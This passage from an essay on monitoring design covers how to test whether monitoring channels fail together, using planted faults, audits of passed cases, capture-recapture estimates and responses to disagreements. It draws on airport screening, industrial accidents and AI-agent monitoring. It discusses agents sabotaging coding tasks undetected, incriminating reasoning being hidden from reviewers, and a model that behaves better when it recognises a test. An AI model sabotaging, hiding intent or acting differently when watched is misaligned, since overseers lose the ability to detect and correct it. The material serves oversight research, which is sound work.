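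If nobody knows where a part or a label came from, it is safer to treat it as shared until someone finds out. Software can do some of the checking. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) describes a tool that reads a map of an agent's logs and warns if they all arrive by one pipeline, though it can't check whether the map is accurate.

### Planting known faults

A list shows how channels could fail together, but not how often they do. To measure that, testers can create bad states on purpose and record which channels miss them. Suppose they plant sabotage in 200 of a coding agent's tasks and get these results:

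| | Probe catches it | Probe misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Action review catches it | 162 | 18 |
| Action review misses it | 8 | 12 |

Of the 200 tasks with planted sabotage, the review missed 20 and the probe missed 30. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about three of the same tasks, but both missed 12. The probe missed only 10% of the sabotage that the review caught, but it missed 60% of the sabotage that got past the review, where a backup matters. With only 20 planted tasks and the same miss rates, we would expect 0.3 joint misses if the errors were independent, so a single joint miss would be weak evidence that they weren't.

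The testers can also read the 12 joint misses to see what they have in common. When all nine of Kohli's language models misjudged the same pair of sentences, about half of their wrong answers were "contradiction", although that was the correct answer for only 16.5% of the pairs in the test. Someone who knew this could look for a monitor without that tendency.

A planted fault has to enter at the start of the channel. At Three Mile Island, a tester who sent the relief valve a signal to close and watched the light would have found nothing wrong, because the light showed whether the signal had been sent, not whether the valve had closed. The fault also needs a definite outcome. Testers can establish whether an agent copied a secret file more easily than whether it meant harm. If they remove the incriminating reasoning from a transcript to make the test harder, even a careful human reader may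 take what remains for an honest mistake.

Airports have used planted faults for years, through a system called threat image projection. It adds stored X-ray pictures of weapons to the scans of 1–4% of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these images, which 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

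Screeners who noticed more of the planted images also found more of the real items. A score one standard deviation higher on the planted images was associated with nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images, some of which look artificial. The images were therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real weapons they would miss. Planted faults that are too easy to detect will probably also make channels look more independent than they are, because channels tend to fail together on hard cases.

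### Auditing cases that every channel passed

Testers can plant only the faults they think of. To estimate how often all the channels miss a fault in ordinary use, somebody has to examine a random sample of real cases that every channel passed, using a more thorough method. An engineer could measure the depth in the tank by hand, or rebuild the agent's program from scratch and check what it does.

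Bad cases may be so rare that a simple random sample finds none. Auditors can sample suspicious cases more heavily, as long as they correct for it afterwards. Suppose every monitor passed 100,000 tasks, and 1,000 of these came close to setting off an alarm:

| Group | Tasks | Audited | Bad tasks found | Estimated bad tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to an alarm | 1,000 | 200 | 4 | 20 |
| All others | 99,000 | 990 | 1 | 100 |

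An auditor who checked only the suspicious tasks would have estimated 20 joint misses instead of 120. The estimate for the larger group is imprecise because it rests on one find, and the true number there could be anywhere from a handful to more than 500. But that find shows why every group should have some chance of selection.

The image-sharing site Pinterest samples this way every day to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules. The sample favours popular and suspicious items but gives every item some chance of selection, and a language model then judges each sampled item (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*).

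An audit of rare events needs a very low false-alarm rate. If one item in 1,000 breaks the rules and the auditor wrongly condemns one good item in 1,000, about half of the violations it reports are false. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction:

true rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

Here f is the share of good items that the auditor flags as bad, and r is the share of bad items that it flags. If the measured rate is 0.2%, f is 0.1% and r is 90%, the true rate is about 0.11%.

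Somebody still has to estimate f and r, usually by comparing the auditor's answers with those of human experts. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that this measures agreement with the experts, not correctness, because experts make mistakes too. It offers a correction for cases where the experts' error rates are known and their errors are independent of the automated judge's, so an audit depends on the same kind of independence it is supposed to test.

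### Estimating joint misses from the overlap

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between the faults two monitors found to estimate how many they both missed. Ecologists use it to count animals, and software engineers adopted it in 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

Suppose one monitor finds 40 faults, another finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second monitor found half of the first one's 40 faults. If the two are independent, it should also have found half of all the faults. Its 30 finds then imply a total of 60:

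estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together the monitors found 50 different faults (40 + 30 − 20), so they both missed about ten. Allowing for chance alone, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 70.

Dependence can cause a larger error than chance. Suppose some faults are easy for both monitors to find and others are hard for both. The second monitor might then find half of the faults that the first found but only a quarter of those it missed. The second found ten faults that the first missed, so the first must have missed 40, and there were 80 faults in all. Both monitors missed 30, three times the estimate. The counts are still 40, 30 and 20, so the error can't be detected from them.

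Underestimates seem to be common. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and all substantially underestimated the remaining faults. When monitors are likely to share weaknesses, an estimate of "ten missed" can sensibly be read as "probably at least ten".

Theodoro showed how much one channel of a different kind can help. The experiment replayed recorded sessions of AI agents and cut off two activity logs at the same time for 15 to 45 seconds. A separate program kept the true count of the agents' actions, which ranged from 316 to 353 per run. Estimates from the two logs alone were on average 54 too low, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs.

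Theodoro then added a record of the final state of the agents' working environment and their outgoing messages. This record showed only about 60% of the actions, because later ones had overwritten or undone the rest, but a logging outage had no effect on it. With this record added, the interval contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded 23 other runs for technical problems, mostly late calls. Counting all of those as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%.

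The method can still fail without warning. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose actions a fifth more often when those actions were also invisible in the final state. The interval then contained the true count only 19% of the time, though it was barely wider than before. The formula also depends on correctly identifying which finds are the same. In one environment, matching records by what the action did, instead of by an exact identifier, cut the success rate from 95% to 40%.

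### Responding when channels disagree

A disagreement proves that at least one channel is wrong. There are three basic ways to respond:

| Response | Delay | Cost of a false alarm | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the odd reading and follow the majority | None | Almost nothing | The majority may share a fault |
| Move to a safe state | None | A shutdown or a blocked task | Stopping may be costly or dangerous itself |
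| Investigate before acting | Minutes to weeks | Staff time | The problem may get worse meanwhile |

Following the majority works well against frequent, independent faults in single instruments. It fails when the outlying reading is correct, as on XL Airways flight 888T. Even where a vote decides what happens next, staff should record the outvoted reading and later find out which channel was right, because each disagreement they resolve this way is another test of independence.

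Whether to stop before investigating a disagreement depends on what the delay could cost. Suppose 2% of disagreements at a plant reflect a real danger, and a real danger has a 10% chance of causing an accident during a two-hour investigation. If an accident costs $10 million, the delay costs 0.02 × 0.1 × $10 million = $20,000 on average, so a $50,000 shutdown isn't worthwhile. If an accident costs $100 million, the delay costs $200,000 on average, and the plant should shut down first. Pausing an AI agent usually costs far less than shutting down a plant, so much weaker evidence can justify it.

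#### Explaining away the odd reading

An investigation does little good if people accept the first explanation that lets them carry on. On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico tested whether cement had sealed the Macondo well. They released the pressure in the well and watched whether it rose again, which would mean oil or gas was leaking in. The pressure in the drill pipe rose every time, eventually reaching 1,400 pounds per square inch. A supervisor reportedly attributed this to a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud above a closed seal pressed on the fluid below it.

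The crew then repeated the test on another pipe that led to the same place. Nothing flowed from it for 30 minutes, while the drill pipe still showed 1,400 psi. The two pressures should have been identical, and nobody seems to have worked out why they weren't. At 8 p.m. the crew and BP's managers on the rig declared the test a success. The well blew out less than two hours later, and 11 people died.

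The bladder effect was a poor explanation, because pressure from the mud should have shown up in both pipes. An explanation for an odd reading should predict something else that staff can check before they rely on the explanation. At about 9:30 p.m., the crew noticed another difference between the two pipes and stopped the pumps to investigate, but they left the well open. Closing the well first would have given them more time to find the cause.

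Frequent false alarms make this kind of dismissal easier. Before staff at THORP found the leak, their sump gauge had given more than 100 false alarms. Real dangers are also rare, and Buser and colleagues cite experiments in which people missed a larger share of what they were searching for when it was rare. Planted images partly counteract this by giving screeners more to find. An operator could similarly mix a few planted alarms with the real ones to check that staff still respond.

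When violations rise suddenly, Pinterest investigates before accepting the rise as real. It labels the same items again and sends the most influential ones to experts. This is reasonable, because false alarms inflate the figure for a rare violation and a day's delay does little harm. But a team that rechecks only bad news will leave errors in its favour uncorrected, so it should also check some sudden falls.

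### When a probe reports trouble but conduct looks clean

Disagreement is hardest to resolve when one channel measures an AI model's internal states and the others measure only its behaviour. An activation probe might indicate that an agent is being deceptive while its actions look harmless. The probe could be wrong, or the agent could be doing something too subtle for the other monitors to detect.

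In *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to persuade most people to take expensive action, such as withdrawing the model. Suppose a well-tested method for reading a model's internal states indicates that one of its actions would have terrible consequences and that this is no accident. Greenblatt expects people to remain unconvinced if they can't see how the action would cause harm, even after an explanation. He thinks they would need to see bad behavior that they can understand.

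This is a claim about persuasion, and Greenblatt accepts that internal evidence has other uses. It can help investigators find situations where the model visibly misbehaves, or support one interpretation of a suspicious act. Staff who believe the evidence can take precautions that cost little. A company could also commit in advance to a costly response if an internal measurement crosses a threshold, so that nobody has to persuade others at the time.

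Some of the replies to Greenblatt question how often the problem would arise. Rohin Shah expects that further work could either turn a good probe's warning into convincing evidence or show that it was a false alarm. *Balancing rigor and utility* describes a result of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment score of 0% on a test, but when researchers removed a pattern in its activations linked to recognising tests, the score rose to 8%, so an internal method had produced bad behaviour that anyone could read.

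Editing a model's activations might cause the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Greenblatt similarly warns that searching too hard for incriminating situations might make any model look bad. Researchers can test whether an edit is causing the behaviour by making other edits of the same size and checking whether the score rises just as much.

Francesca Gomez compares probes to recordings of electrical activity in the brain. Doctors sometimes treat a patient who has no outward symptoms on the basis of such a recording, because experience has linked certain patterns to illness. Probes could earn similar trust if their warnings about today's models regularly matched misconduct that people could see. Gomez adds that this would work only if the people in charge wanted to know the truth, since others could easily dismiss a signal they didn't understand.

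Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more optimistic about internal evidence. In an essay that Greenblatt quotes, Amodei argues that the debate over AI risk is polarised partly because researchers cannot catch models "red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts. Aaron Scher doubts that evidence from models' behaviour is enough either, because examples of misbehaviour have hardly affected public debate, even though they are much stronger than internal evidence.

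Greenblatt is probably right about the most expensive decisions, at least until probes have a long public record. But a company doesn't need to convince the public before it pauses one agent, limits its access or tests it in similar situations. It can take those steps on a probe's warning alone and wait for more evidence before withdrawing the model. Good behaviour should reassure the company less if the model may have known that someone was watching.

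### How often to test again

Channels that are independent today may not stay that way. Two sensor makers can start buying the same chip, or one can take over the other. A company might upgrade its reasoning monitor and its auditor to the same new language model because it is cheaper and more accurate. If the engineer who insisted on separate technicians for two instruments leaves without recording why, a new manager may give both jobs to one person to save money.

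Each of these changes would alter the list of what the channels share, so the people who approve purchases, upgrades and contracts should keep it current. If a change creates a new link between the channels, they need another round of planted faults before anyone relies on them again. An update to the agent being monitored is a reason to retest AI monitors, even if the monitors stay the same.

Regular tests are also necessary because some changes go unnoticed. Suppose a harmful link appears on average five years after the last one was removed, and a test always finds it. With yearly tests, the link lasts six months on average before it is found, so it is present about 9% of the time. Monthly tests would cut that to under 1%. But if a yearly test has only an even chance of finding the link, the link is present about 23% of the time. Making that test fully reliable would help as much as running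 it three times as often.

The tests can also become less informative over time. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, about 93 planted images per screener were enough at first to separate strong screeners from weak ones with modest reliability. Four years later it took 189 to do so, because most screeners were noticing nearly all of the images. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images, though the airport replaced at least 10% of them each year. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores, which gives screeners a reason to learn the images.

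Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average detection rate approaches 90%. In *Covert Testing*, the US Transportation Security Administration described a similar policy for its undercover tests, in which testers start again with harder methods once officers consistently discover the current ones.
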